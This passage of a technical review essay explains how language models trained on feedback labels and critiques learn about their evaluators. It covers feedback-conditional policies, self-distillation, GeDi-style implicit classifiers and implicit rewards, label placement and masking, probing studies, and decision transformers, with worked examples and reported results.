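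Luo and colleagues say the method works without verifiers, conversion to scores or data filtering, but their experiments used all three to some extent. They checked correctness to select the offline training data and used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to assemble the pool of praise. GPT-5-nano's prompt also contained the reference answer to each problem, so the critiques were probably right about final answers most of the time. This makes the experiment a poor test of what a model learns from a mistaken critic.

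### Requesting criticism and particular styles

To find out whether the model had learned to use the critiques, Luo and colleagues put four different ones in the prompt and tested it on MATH500, a set of competition problems:

| Critique in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Answers containing code (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5 | 22.7 | 605 |
| Incoherent, incomplete and unfocused | 17.1 | 55.6 | 1,442 |
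| Correct but verbose | 61.1 | 46.3 | 722 |
| Correct and clear, with superfluous code | 53.9 | 74.3 | 659 |

The starting model had scored 63.8%, so training on bad answers had evidently not stopped the model from giving good ones. When the researchers gave the same critiques to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model trained to follow instructions, its accuracy stayed between 76.2% and 77.5%, which shows that understanding the critique was not enough to produce the effect.

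Many answers may have failed because they rambled, since the critique called for incoherent writing and the answers became more than twice as long. The drop to 17.1% therefore doesn't show that the model could distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The last row is harder to explain, because that critique also included "correct" but accuracy was 14.6 points lower than with full praise. The model may have written code it could not run, or it may have learned that GPT-5-nano's criticisms of code usually accompanied weaker answers. Either way, it did not treat "correct" as independent of style.

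### What a critique reveals about its author

A "good" or "bad" label carries at most one bit of information. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that a critique can locate an error, identify a constraint that the answer broke or suggest a fix. A critique can also reveal things about the evaluator.

When the hurried rater approves a wrong answer, her label doesn't show whether she checked the facts and made a mistake or never checked them. If she writes "Authoritative and easy to follow", her comment suggests that the tone influenced her. Over many comments, a model could also learn her standards from which qualities she regularly mentions and which she never mentions. If she often praises clarity but never mentions sources, she probably doesn't check them.

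The prompt for GPT-5-nano's critiques listed correctness, logical rigor, completeness and clarity as things to consider, and these terms recur throughout the paper's examples. It also prohibited the summaries from stating where an answer went wrong. A model trained on these summaries could therefore learn the evaluator's general standards, but not which step of a proof it objected to.

One of GPT-5-nano's recurring preferences was for concise answers, and this made the online stage of training unstable. When the requested praise included concision, short answers earned more of that praise, and training on them made the next answers even shorter. The researchers therefore removed length-related praise from the pool, and answers then grew steadily longer. The trained model had clearly picked up and amplified its evaluator's preference, but it could have done so just by learning to associate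 the word "concise" with short answers.

Less informative comments also improved accuracy. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-nano imitate both a professional reviewer and an ordinary user, who had to avoid technical detail and might write "I'm satisfied with the final result". In a smaller training setup, average math accuracy rose from 27.0% before training to 35.3% with the reviewer's comments and 32.8% with the user's. Comments from real users might help less. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of comment in one response, with the reference answer in its prompt, so its imitation user was probably happier with correct answers than a real user would have been.

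A rater's written reason may also differ from her real one. If an assertive tone sways the hurried rater, she might sincerely describe a wrong answer as "accurate". Her critique then contains the mistake without revealing its cause. A model could identify her blind spot only if it had some other way to tell that the answer was wrong, and a distinct representation would require this. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training with language feedback, warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones.

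Luo and colleagues also argue that scores are inadequate because people's feedback can be mixed, emotional or uncertain. "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" has no obvious numerical value, but it indicates that the evaluator couldn't judge the answer. A model that learned when its evaluator is unsure would have some information about the limits of her judgment, which a forced choice between "good" and "bad" would hide.

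### Models that serve as their own teachers

A feedback-conditional policy needs a critique in its prompt whenever someone uses it. Several methods from 2026 use feedback only during training, when the model with the feedback in its prompt teaches the same model without it.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. It works as follows:

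1. The model, acting as the student, answers a question.
2. The environment returns feedback, such as an error message from running the student's code.
3. The same model, now with the feedback in its prompt, acts as the teacher. It does not write a new answer but recalculates the probability of each token in the student's answer.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

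In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The student's function does so, and the feedback is "Don't include n". The teacher's probabilities fall at the few tokens responsible for including n and barely change elsewhere. The training signal for a token is

log [ π(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / π(token | question, earlier tokens) ].

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the signal is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, and training makes the token less likely. GRPO gives every token in the answer the same signal, based on the answer's overall score.

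On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many sampled answers. The gains were larger for larger models, which fits the method's reliance on the model's existing ability to understand feedback.

SDPO relies on the model's existing understanding of feedback. It never trains the model to predict text from feedback, because the training step changes the student's predictions and treats the teacher's as fixed targets. The finished model also needs no verdict in its prompt, so any preferences it absorbed from the evaluator affect its ordinary answers. In the programming experiments, the feedback was mostly facts about what happened when the code ran. Feedback from a mistaken human would probably push the student toward that person's mistakes in the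 same way, unless the teacher discounted them.

The form of the feedback can make a large difference. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) had a separate critic model comment on a solution step by step. This beat GRPO by 16.11 points and beat giving the teacher a correct solution by 5.27 points. A correct solution usually differs from the student's in wording and approach, so it pushes the student to change every token, including those in steps that were already right.

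Feedback does not always help, though. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors. The success rate was 26.3% with feedback about how the code ran and 30.4% when the teacher received only the original prompt. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) also found that raw feedback could be inadequate, and recovered much of the lost performance by having the teacher first work out what caused the failure. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) shows theoretically that existing self-distillation objectives don't guarantee steady improvement in reward, even when the teacher is better than the student on average.

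The student can also write the feedback itself. The evaluator is then the model being trained, so its standards can change during training. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) compared feedback written by the student with feedback from GPT-5 mini.

Song and colleagues have the model write a second answer after reading a critique, then train it to produce such answers without the critique. They also tried ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts, which improved the second answers but hardly changed the first. Learning to respond to an evaluator's comments therefore did not by itself teach the model to anticipate them.

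A companion method trains the model to predict the critique, with the explicit aim of modeling whoever provides it. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) combined feedback prediction with self-distillation for models that act as agents. It found that learning to predict feedback made the model a better teacher, and that self-distillation made it better at predicting feedback. The feedback in those experiments was the environment's response to the model's actions, so it is still unclear whether the same holds for an evaluator's opinions.

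## What the training objective requires the model to learn

A model that perfectly predicts text from a verdict also contains most of the information needed to predict the verdict from text. Some short algebra shows how to recover this implicit evaluator from the model's probabilities.

### Recovering the verdict from the text

Let y be a text, and let p(y | good) be its probability among approved texts. Bayes' rule, which reverses conditional probabilities, gives

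p(good | y) = p(y | good) · p(good) / p(y).

The same equation holds for "bad". Dividing one by the other removes p(y):

p(good | y) / p(bad | y) = [p(y | good) / p(y | bad)] × [p(good) / p(bad)].

The left side is the odds that the evaluator approves y. The first bracket is how much more probable y is among approved texts than among rejected ones, and the second is the prior odds of approval. A label-conditioned model gives p(y | good) when prompted with the "good" label and p(y | bad) when prompted with the "bad" label.

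Suppose the hurried rater sees answers that are correct 60% of the time and sound confident half the time, independently of whether they are correct. She approves 66.5% of them overall, at these rates:

| Answer | Share of all answers | Her approval rate | Share of approved answers | Share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.429 | 0.045 |
| Correct, plain | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.361 | 0.179 |
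| Wrong, confident | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.239 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.537 |

A label-conditioned model learns the last two columns. Her approval rate for confident errors follows from them. Dividing 0.180 by 0.239 and multiplying by the prior odds (0.665/0.335, or 1.985) gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.60. No training example contained that number, but a perfect model's probabilities imply it. The same calculation for plain errors gives 0.10, so the probabilities also imply her blind spot for confident errors.

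With real questions, every term in the identity depends on the question, because raters approve answers to easy questions more often. If developers never train the model to predict the label, an observer can't calculate the prior odds for a particular question from the model's probabilities. The observer could still use those probabilities to rank answers to that question by how likely the rater is to approve them, but would need to get the approval rate from another source.

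### A label-conditioned model as a judge

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, turned the identity into a working tool. They fine-tuned a language model with 345 million parameters on labeled text, such as positive and negative movie reviews. They then used it to steer GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had not trained on the labels. For each new token, the method works as follows:

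1. Run the small model twice on the text so far, once with each label.
2. For every possible next token, use the identity to calculate the probability that the text would have the desired label if that token came next.
3. Multiply the large model's probability for each token by the result of step 2, raised to a high power (30 in most experiments). Discard candidates that fit the label poorly, then choose a token.

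An ordinary classifier would have to process the text again for each of more than 20,000 candidate tokens, but the small model can score them all in two runs. Steering GPT2-XL this way raised its time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds, while an earlier method that repeatedly adjusted the model's activations took 3.116 seconds.

When the small model generated text itself, it produced the requested sentiment in movie reviews but tended to turn prompts on other subjects into movie reviews. When it only steered GPT2-XL, it controlled the sentiment of text on many subjects. Words like "cinematic" are common after both labels, so their probabilities cancel in the ratio, leaving mainly what distinguishes positive from negative.

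### Why real models are imperfect judges

Earlier work had found that models trained only to predict the next token usually classify less accurately than models trained to classify, so Krause and colleagues added a second term to the loss (the quantity that training reduces). This term penalized the model when the identity gave the wrong label. It improved classification on all three of their datasets but made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

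The extra term also made the model follow the requested label more reliably. On one task, the model had to write a sentence that either contradicted a given statement or followed from it. Human annotators agreed with the requested label for 75.3% of samples after ordinary training and for 79.0% to 81.8% after training with the extra term.

The hurried rater's example suggests why ordinary training falls short. In next-token training, the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, and the loss for predicting a fair coin toss is one bit. In the example, knowing the label reduces uncertainty about which of the four kinds of answer will follow by only 0.33 bits on average. Using the label can therefore lower the average loss per answer by at most that much, spread over all the answer's tokens, while the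 exact wording of a long answer can easily add hundreds of bits.

Most of the saving, 0.22 bits, comes from learning how often the evaluator approves correct and wrong answers. The other 0.11 bits come from learning how she responds to tone, including her tendency to approve confident errors. A model that couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones would save 0.07 bits by learning her response to tone alone. So the objective does reward learning the evaluator's mistakes, but only slightly, and a weak model may learn her preference for confidence without learning much about correctness.

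Small errors also compound over a long text. If a model overestimates the ratio by 1% at each of 200 tokens, its estimate of the odds will be about seven times too high. Krause and colleagues divided the log probabilities by the length of the text, which they found more robust for texts of varying length, but the result is no longer exactly the probability in the identity.

### Approved text without labels

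Labels are not the only way to get an implicit evaluator. Suppose developers discard every rejected answer and train a copy of the base model on the rest. Bayes' rule then gives

p(y | good) / p(y) = p(good | y) / p(good).

The trained copy gives p(y | good), and the base model gives p(y) as long as it wrote the original answers. For the four kinds of answer in the table, the ratios p(y | good)/p(y) are 1.43, 1.20, 0.90 and 0.15. Multiplying them by 0.665 gives the rater's approval rates. An observer who doesn't know that constant can still see that she approves confident errors six times as often as plain ones.

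The comparison needs two models, however, because the copy no longer has the base model's probabilities. The copy alone isn't enough to tell which features of its answers come from the rater's choices and which were already common. A label-conditioned model has both sides of the comparison in one set of weights, but it may never make the comparison internally.

Luo and colleagues prove that the ideal feedback-conditional policy also solves a reinforcement learning problem. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator would give the requested feedback, and the model is penalized for moving away from the starting model, as is commonly done in RLHF. In the ideal case, one can therefore recover the reward, up to a constant for each question, by comparing the trained model with the starting model.

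Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, study this comparison directly. For a prompt x, they define the implicit reward of a response as

β · ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model, usually the one it started from, and β is a fixed positive number. Any language model defines such a reward. The researchers compared it with an explicit reward model, which calculates a score from the language model's final activations. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

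The explicit reward models usually ranked paraphrased or translated responses more accurately than the implicit ones did, but on math and code the implicit ones did about as well or better. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit models' dependence on specific tokens. Training that raises the implicit reward of one response may not raise it for another with the same meaning but different wording, and can even lower it.

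Those models learned from pairs, not from labels in the prompt, so it is an inference that label-conditioned models have the same weakness. If they do, an implicit evaluator might learn some of the hurried rater's mistakes as a list of phrases. It might reproduce her liking for "clearly" and "certainly" but fail to predict that she also likes answers that sound confident in other words.

Another of their experiments measured how well a model judges answers separately from how well it writes them. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on graphs and proposed routes through them. A correct route, known as a Hamiltonian cycle, visits every point once and returns to the start. On new graphs, the implicit reward ranked correct routes above incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. But the model generated no correct routes. Training can make a correct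 route far more probable and still leave it too improbable to appear in practice. An implicit evaluator can thus be accurate about answers that its own model can't write, so poor output is not evidence that the model learned nothing about the evaluator.

### What the identity leaves open

The identity relates one set of output probabilities to another, however the model computes them. For example, a system could consist of two separate networks, one trained on the rater's approved answers and one on her rejected answers, with a switch that reads the label and turns on the matching network. If both networks were perfect, the system would satisfy the identity exactly. But neither network would contain an estimate of her verdict, which someone could get only by running both and dividing one's output probability by the other's.

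A real label-conditioned model is one network, and there is a reason to think it might do something more economical. At each step, a perfect model's next-token probabilities satisfy

p(token | text so far, good) = p(token | text so far) × p(good | text so far, token) / p(good | text so far).

The last fraction is the factor by which the token changes the chance of approval. In the example, a confident-sounding opening raises that chance from 66.5% to 81%. The "good" label should therefore raise the probability of such an opening from 50% to about 61%. After a confident opening, the label should also raise the probability of a correct answer from 60% to about 70%.

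The model could produce these adjustments by keeping a running estimate of approval in its activations and using it to reweight every possible token. This might take up less of the network's limited capacity than learning approved and rejected text separately. The model could instead learn thousands of small associations between the label and particular words, with no central estimate. The loss depends only on the resulting probabilities, so it doesn't directly favor either solution.

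In this example, the objective does require a perfect model to respond to both correctness and tone, because the rater's approval rate depends on both. But the model could do this without representing her verdict separately from the truth. It could have one feature for correctness and another for tone, and combine their effects only in the probabilities it assigns to words.

### Where the label goes

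Whether the model ever has to produce a verdict depends on where developers put the label and whether they include it in the loss. Developers can mask a label, which means that the model still reads it but receives no penalty for failing to predict it. The three main arrangements lead to different tasks:

| Position of the label | What the model learns to predict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the text, masked | The text, given its verdict | Luo and colleagues, critiques |
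| Before each sentence, predicted | Each sentence, given its verdict, and the next verdict, given everything earlier | Korbak and colleagues, "good" and "bad" tokens |
| After the text, predicted | The verdict, given the text | Song and colleagues, feedback modeling |

Luo and colleagues call their setup inverse dynamics, a term from robotics for inferring which action led to a known result. Forward dynamics means predicting the result of an action. For a question x, an answer o and a critique c, the inverse objective maximizes log π(o | x, c), and the forward objective maximizes log π(c | x, o). Ordinary fine-tuning uses no critique and maximizes log π(o | x).

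With forward prediction, the model explicitly judges each answer by outputting the probability of each verdict at the end. It calculates these probabilities from its final activations, so if it predicts well, those activations must contain a decodable representation of the verdict. In the hurried rater's case, a perfect model would cut the loss on the label from 0.92 bits to 0.59. The total reduction is the same 0.33 bits as before, but all of it is now on one token, which gives training a much clearer signal about the evaluator. GeDi's extra loss term achieved the same thing by other means.

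### Which arrangement Korbak and colleagues used

The formula for conditional training includes the tags, so the models learned to predict them. The code that Korbak and colleagues released is consistent with this. According to its documentation, standard and conditional training use the same objective, a thin wrapper around the usual next-token loss, and none of the listed objectives masks the tags. The same objective appears in the settings for a code-style run on *final-conditional*, a model page by co-author kejian.

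The way the models generated code also fits this. In the toxicity and personal-information experiments, the researchers blocked both tokens after the opening "good". In the code-style experiment, they blocked only "bad", let the model write a "good" token before each new line, and deleted those tokens afterward. The model must have learned where the tokens belong, which masked training would not have taught it.

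These tags come before the text they describe, so the model has to predict from the earlier sentences and their tags whether the next sentence will pass the classifier. This prediction supplies the prior odds that the identity needs, which a masked label does not. The model never has to classify a sentence it has just read, and the tags of nearly all earlier sentences are already in its context. Predicting the harm tag of Maini and colleagues is closer to classification, because that tag appears partway through the passage it describes.

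In the toxicity experiment, forecasting the tags well also reduces the loss very little. About 95% of sentences got the "bad" token, so a model that ignored the text and always gave "bad" a probability of 95% would have an average loss of only 0.29 bits per tag. Better forecasting could reduce the loss by at most that amount per sentence. Including the tags in the loss therefore makes Korbak and colleagues' models somewhat more likely to contain a forecast of the evaluator, but it doesn't amount to training them as judges.

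### Masking labels partway through training

Developers can also change what the model must predict partway through training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from the StepFun Team, describes a model with 196 billion parameters whose training documents began with a line of metadata giving the content type, language, subject area and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion of its 17.2 trillion pretraining tokens, the model learned to predict this line as well as the document. The developers then masked the line for the rest of pretraining. They hypothesized that the model had by then learned to use the metadata, so masking it would direct all further training toward the text.

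The metadata did not include a verdict, so the model had no evaluator to learn about. The case still shows that developers of large current models treat label prediction as optional. It also shows why including labels in the loss can teach a model little about evaluation. When labels come at the start of a document, the model predicts them before it processes the text. It can learn how common each label is and which details tend to go together, such as a source and its language, but not how to judge the document.

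*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi et al., 2025) compared label positions by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages. The models had to predict labels placed after the page, while labels placed before it were masked from the loss. Two of the labels recorded an evaluator's judgment of the page's educational value. The evaluator was a small model trained on 410,000 ratings by a version of Llama 3. One label rounded its score to one of three levels, and the other divided it about ten times more finely.

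Average results on nine benchmarks, in percent, were as follows:

| Label | Before the page, masked | After the page, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Quality in three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Finely divided quality score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |

Standard training scored 46.7. The differences are small, but the label with three values worked best as a target after the page, while the finer score worked best before it. The three-value label may carry too little information to help much with predicting a whole page but still be useful to predict. Predicting the finer score may require the model to learn distinctions that reflect the scorer's quirks more than the page. This explanation remains untested because Fan and colleagues measured general ability here, not how well the models reproduced the scorer's judgments.

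Luo and colleagues argue that forward prediction is less practical when the evaluators are real users, because the distribution of their feedback is hard to model and a model can use it more easily as input than as a target. Song and colleagues argue for predicting detailed critiques, because predicting the critique of a failed answer gives the model a training signal at every word. After training, their model can also critique its own answers and use the critiques to revise them without an evaluator.

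In their experiments, learning to predict critiques also improved the model's first answers. The model uses the same weights to write answers and predict critiques, so what it learned about the critic could have influenced its answers. It could also have improved by learning more about the problems, because an accurate critique contains information about the task as well as the critic.

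## What probes find inside models trained with labels

The training objective allows several internal solutions, so researchers have to inspect a model's activations to find out which one it learned. Two teams did this in 2025 with models trained on labeled text, and their results seem to conflict. One team found that training with labels made the label harder to read from the activations, and the other found that it made the label easier to read.

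### Hidden labels in artificial grammars

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) used artificial languages so that they could control exactly what each label meant. Every sentence starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with two or three new symbols, further rules replace each of those, and after five rounds the sentence has between 32 and 243 tokens. Each round has two possible sets of rules, and a coin toss decides which set applies to the whole sentence. Five tosses give 32 possible grammars, and the labels record the results of the tosses.

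The researchers trained 12-layer models from scratch. They put labels for the first round, the first three or all five before half of the training sentences, and uninformative filler tokens before the other half. For a comparison model, they put filler before every sentence. The loss covered the sentences but not the labels, so no model was trained to predict a label.

At test time, every model received filler in place of the labels so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting a copy of the label from the prompt. The researchers averaged the activations over five consecutive tokens and trained a linear classifier for each round's label. A result counted as correct only if all the classifiers were right, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time for one label and about 3% for all five.

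Given only the first five tokens of a sentence, the probes performed at about chance on the models trained with three or five labels and notably better on the model trained without labels. By 50 to 100 tokens, the gap had largely closed.

The models' writing showed the same weakness. Higuchi and colleagues gave each model the start of a sentence and measured how often it produced a grammatical whole:

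| Labels in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| First round | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| First three rounds | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| All five rounds | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

Next-token loss showed none of this. At the position where the five-token prompts end, the loss was 0.8867 for the model trained without labels and 0.8866 for the model trained with all five labels. When the researchers supplied the labels at test time, the loss fell substantially, so the models had learned to use them.

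Higuchi and colleagues explain the result by splitting the prediction into two parts. Without a label, a model's prediction has to average over the possible labels:

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, label) · p(label | text),

where the sum runs over all the labels. The last factor is the inference from the text to the label. If the prompt already contains the label, only one term of the sum remains and that inference drops out. The labeled models therefore had a reason to infer the labels on only half of their training sentences, while the comparison model had one on every sentence. A long prompt contains so much evidence about the grammar that even a poorly trained inference succeeds, but five tokens contain very little.

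This account fits the results, but the experiments did not test it separately. Half as much practice doesn't obviously explain a fall all the way to chance.

### Quality scores on web pages

Fan and colleagues, who compared labels before and after web pages, also probed their models. Their quality scores came from a small model trained on Llama-3-70B-Instruct's ratings, from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational). The training data included only pages whose score rounded to at least 3, so the coarse label was 3, 4 or 5. The fine label gave the score in tenths of a point, from 25 to 50. The researchers left out the label 10% of the time.

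For the quality probe, Fan and colleagues sampled 15,000 pages, 5,000 at each coarse score. For each layer of the model, they trained a small three-layer neural network to predict the score from the activations at the 100th token, or at the last token of a shorter page. They tested each probe on pages they had held back. The models trained with labels in front received an empty pair of label markers, so these probes could not copy the answer from the prompt either.

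The standard model had the lowest accuracy. Quality was most decodable in models trained with fine quality scores or with web addresses.

The result for web addresses makes the result for scores harder to interpret, because a model can evidently come to represent quality better without seeing any scores. Fan and colleagues suggest that an address carries information about quality, but it isn't a verdict. The standard model was also the worst of the group when the researchers probed for a page's topic and for the author of a newspaper article, so labels may have improved the models' representations in general. More capable models also gave higher probe accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B did better than the models in the study, which are about the same size, and the 7-billion-parameter version did better still.

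The output of the model trained with fine scores at the end gave stronger evidence that it had learned about its scorer. The researchers gave it a page followed by the marker that opens a label, and it predicted the evaluator's two-digit score, in tenths of a point. The paper calls these predictions "highly accurate" but gives no figure.

Probes decoded quality slightly better from this fine-score model than from the one trained with coarse scores at the end, but they decoded topic less well, especially in the early layers. Fan and colleagues think the fine-score model concentrated on predicting the exact score at the expense of more useful skills. It could instead have predicted just the first digit and learned much the same thing as the coarse model.

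Another of their experiments used no scores. They put the same five new, meaningless tokens in front of training pages and later measured how strongly the model drew on each token as it processed synthetic documents of low, medium and high quality. The pattern differed by quality level but did not clearly differ by topic or format. Some internal structure related to quality can therefore develop without scores.

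### Why both results can be right

Context length explains much of the apparent conflict. Fan and colleagues probed at the 100th token, where Higuchi and colleagues' labeled models had nearly caught up. Probing the web models after five tokens might reveal the same deficit.

Differences in label dropout don't explain why the deficits differ. Higuchi and colleagues withheld labels from half of the training sentences, while Fan and colleagues withheld them only 10% of the time. If practice without labels were the main factor, the web models should have had the larger deficit.

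The probes also differed. A linear classifier can only take a weighted sum of the activations, while a three-layer network can combine them in ways the language model itself may never do. Fan and colleagues' probes could therefore have detected quality from patterns that a linear probe would miss. But Fan and colleagues used the same kind of probe on the standard model, so the extra flexibility doesn't by itself explain why the labeled models did better.

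The labels themselves may matter more. In the artificial grammars, the coin tosses come before the sentence and determine what can appear in it, so a model trained without labels has to infer them to predict well. Supplying the tosses as labels removes that need. An evaluator's verdict, by contrast, comes after the text and doesn't affect it.

The hurried rater in the worked example illustrates the difference. An answer that starts confidently has an 81% chance of her approval and a 60% chance of being correct. A model trained without her labels needs only the 60%, which it can learn directly from the answers. It has no need to estimate her verdict, so adding labels can't remove one. Educational value falls somewhere between the two cases, because recognizing that a page comes from a textbook helps a model predict the next sentence.

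No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so this reconciliation is an inference. An earlier result is consistent with it. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* placed toxicity labels before part of the training text, then tested, without those labels, whether the models could identify posts that were offensive, lewd or deliberately insulting. Models trained with labels written as instructions had an average score 1.3% higher than that of the standard models. Each test prompt contained 32 solved examples, so the models had far more than five tokens of context.

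### Harmful text with and without labels

Two studies of harmful text help separate the effect of labels from the effect of the text they describe. Maini and colleagues designed their harm tag partly to help a model develop distinct internal representations of safe and unsafe text. Sam and colleagues tested whether it did. They introduced the tag and other safety measures at different points in pretraining, then trained linear probes on the final layer to separate safe from unsafe web pages, using safety scores from GPT-4o-mini as the correct answers. The earlier the measures began, the better the probes separated the two groups, and the effect was clearest when the measures included the tag.

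Unlike the labels in the grammar experiments, this tag appears inside the passage and the model has to predict it, so recognizing harmful text as it appears lowers the loss. But the models saw only safe text until the measures began, so starting the measures earlier also meant more training on material derived from harmful pages. Comparing start times therefore can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of that exposure.

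Exposure alone, without labels, can make a difference. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of unlabeled text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up 0% to 25% of the data.

The researchers then gave the models 8,960 short texts that people had marked as toxic or not, and trained a separate linear probe on each attention head's activations at the last token. The probes' average accuracy was higher in the model trained with 25% forum text than in the model trained with none (p = 0.0002). The difference was only about one percentage point, but the forum-trained model also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate.

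Li and colleagues' explanation is that a network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so features share directions in activation space, and a rare feature tends to overlap with others. They measured a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's direction, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means complete overlap. In a toy transformer with 12 features and four dimensions, the entanglement of rare features fell as the researchers added more examples of them. By this account, training a model on more toxic text should make its toxicity direction overlap less with those of other features.

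The team also tested whether the representation affected behavior. They pushed the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity as the model wrote, then scored the output from 0 to 100 with Perspective API:

| Model | Toxicity without steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.40 | 36.30 | 19.82 |
| 10% forum text | 49.50 | 16.25 | 2.63 |

The model trained with forum text was more toxic to begin with but much easier to steer. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering had little effect on their predictions. For comparison, Li and colleagues also trained two models with the labels from *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. When prompted for non-toxic text, the model trained with numerical scores had a toxicity of 22.02 and the one trained with instructions had a toxicity of 18.99.

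So a model can acquire a decodable and causal representation of toxicity without training on labels. Label-conditioned models also train on text that a filter would have removed, and that text may improve their representations regardless of the labels' effect. To isolate the labels' effect, researchers need a comparison model trained on the same text without them. Higuchi et al. and Fan et al. both had one.

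Ordinary models also contain decodable information about reward. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) used linear regression on a model's internal states to predict the average reward that an automatic checker would give its answers to a prompt. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) found a small set of neurons whose activations reflect how likely the current attempt is to succeed. It trained its probe to make consistent predictions from one step of an answer to the next, because a probe trained only on the final reward might just learn which questions are easy. These methods, like Jiang and colleagues' direction for success, don't require training on feedback labels. A probe that finds expected approval in a label-conditioned model therefore has to be compared with one on a similar model trained without labels.

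### How strongly models respond to the label

A model can learn from a label only if it uses the label to make predictions. In a decision transformer, the target return sometimes has surprisingly little influence on the predictions.

A transformer updates its activations for each token with a weighted sum of information from that token and earlier ones. The weights, called attention scores, add up to one. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) examined these scores in the first layer of a decision transformer that controlled a simulated four-legged robot. When the model chose an action, it gave most of its attention to tokens for the robot's states and very little to the return-to-go tokens.

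The model's behavior also suggested this. If the model had followed its instructions, the return-to-go would have reached zero at the end of each episode. Instead, it fell in a nearly straight line to far below zero for every target the researchers tried, because the robot kept collecting reward at about the same rate even after meeting the target.

On a scale from 0 (the lowest target) to 100 (the highest), the model missed its target by an average of 23.2 points. Tanaka and colleagues then built a version that processes the returns separately, so that part of its attention can go only to them, and its average error was 3.5 points. In Pong, where Chen and colleagues had found a near-perfect match between target and result, the standard model missed by 20.4 points and the new one by 10.4.

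*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) found similar problems in several variants of the decision transformer, with large gaps between requested and achieved returns. With HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing the requested return had almost no effect. The paper's remedy adds a penalty whenever a request for a higher return leads to an action with a lower estimated value.

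Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that most return tokens are redundant. The difference between two successive returns-to-go is a reward the agent has already received, so under standard assumptions only the latest token adds information. They removed the return tokens from the sequence and used the latest value to adjust the network's activations just before it chose an action. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. Merely blocking attention to the older return tokens raised it to 69.1. The same group's follow-up, *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), also improved on the standard model by combining the return with the robot's state before the transformer processes it.

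Attention scores alone are weak evidence of how much a model uses a label. When Fan and colleagues trained models with web addresses, much of the attention went to the opening "https://", which doesn't help predict the page. Training with only that prefix gave an average benchmark score of 46.6, about the same as standard training (46.7). The site's domain received little attention, yet training with the domain alone gave 47.2. The robots' missed targets are therefore better evidence that the models were neglecting the label than the small attention scores are.

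These labels are game scores and robot rewards. Language models can respond much more strongly to a label, as the "good" token's effect on toxicity shows. But a weak response would limit what conditioning could teach a model about its evaluator. Researchers can test how strongly a model responds by changing the label and measuring how much the output changes.

### Decodable verdicts and the scorer's mistakes

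The evidence from label-conditioned models supports the first two of the four claims about modeling an evaluator. Fan and colleagues' model with fine scores at the end outputs the verdict directly, so its evaluator is more than implicit. Their probes and those of Sam and colleagues also decoded the evaluators' verdicts from the models' representations, but comparisons with other models leave it unclear how much the labels contributed.

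Even a successful probe may depend on incidental clues. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency scores from their writing. The probes averaged 0.587 on writing from the collections they had trained on and 0.379 on writing from new ones, on an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that they tended to rely on a text's language and topic. Fan and colleagues drew their training and test pages from a single collection, so their quality probes could have relied on topics that tend to score highly.

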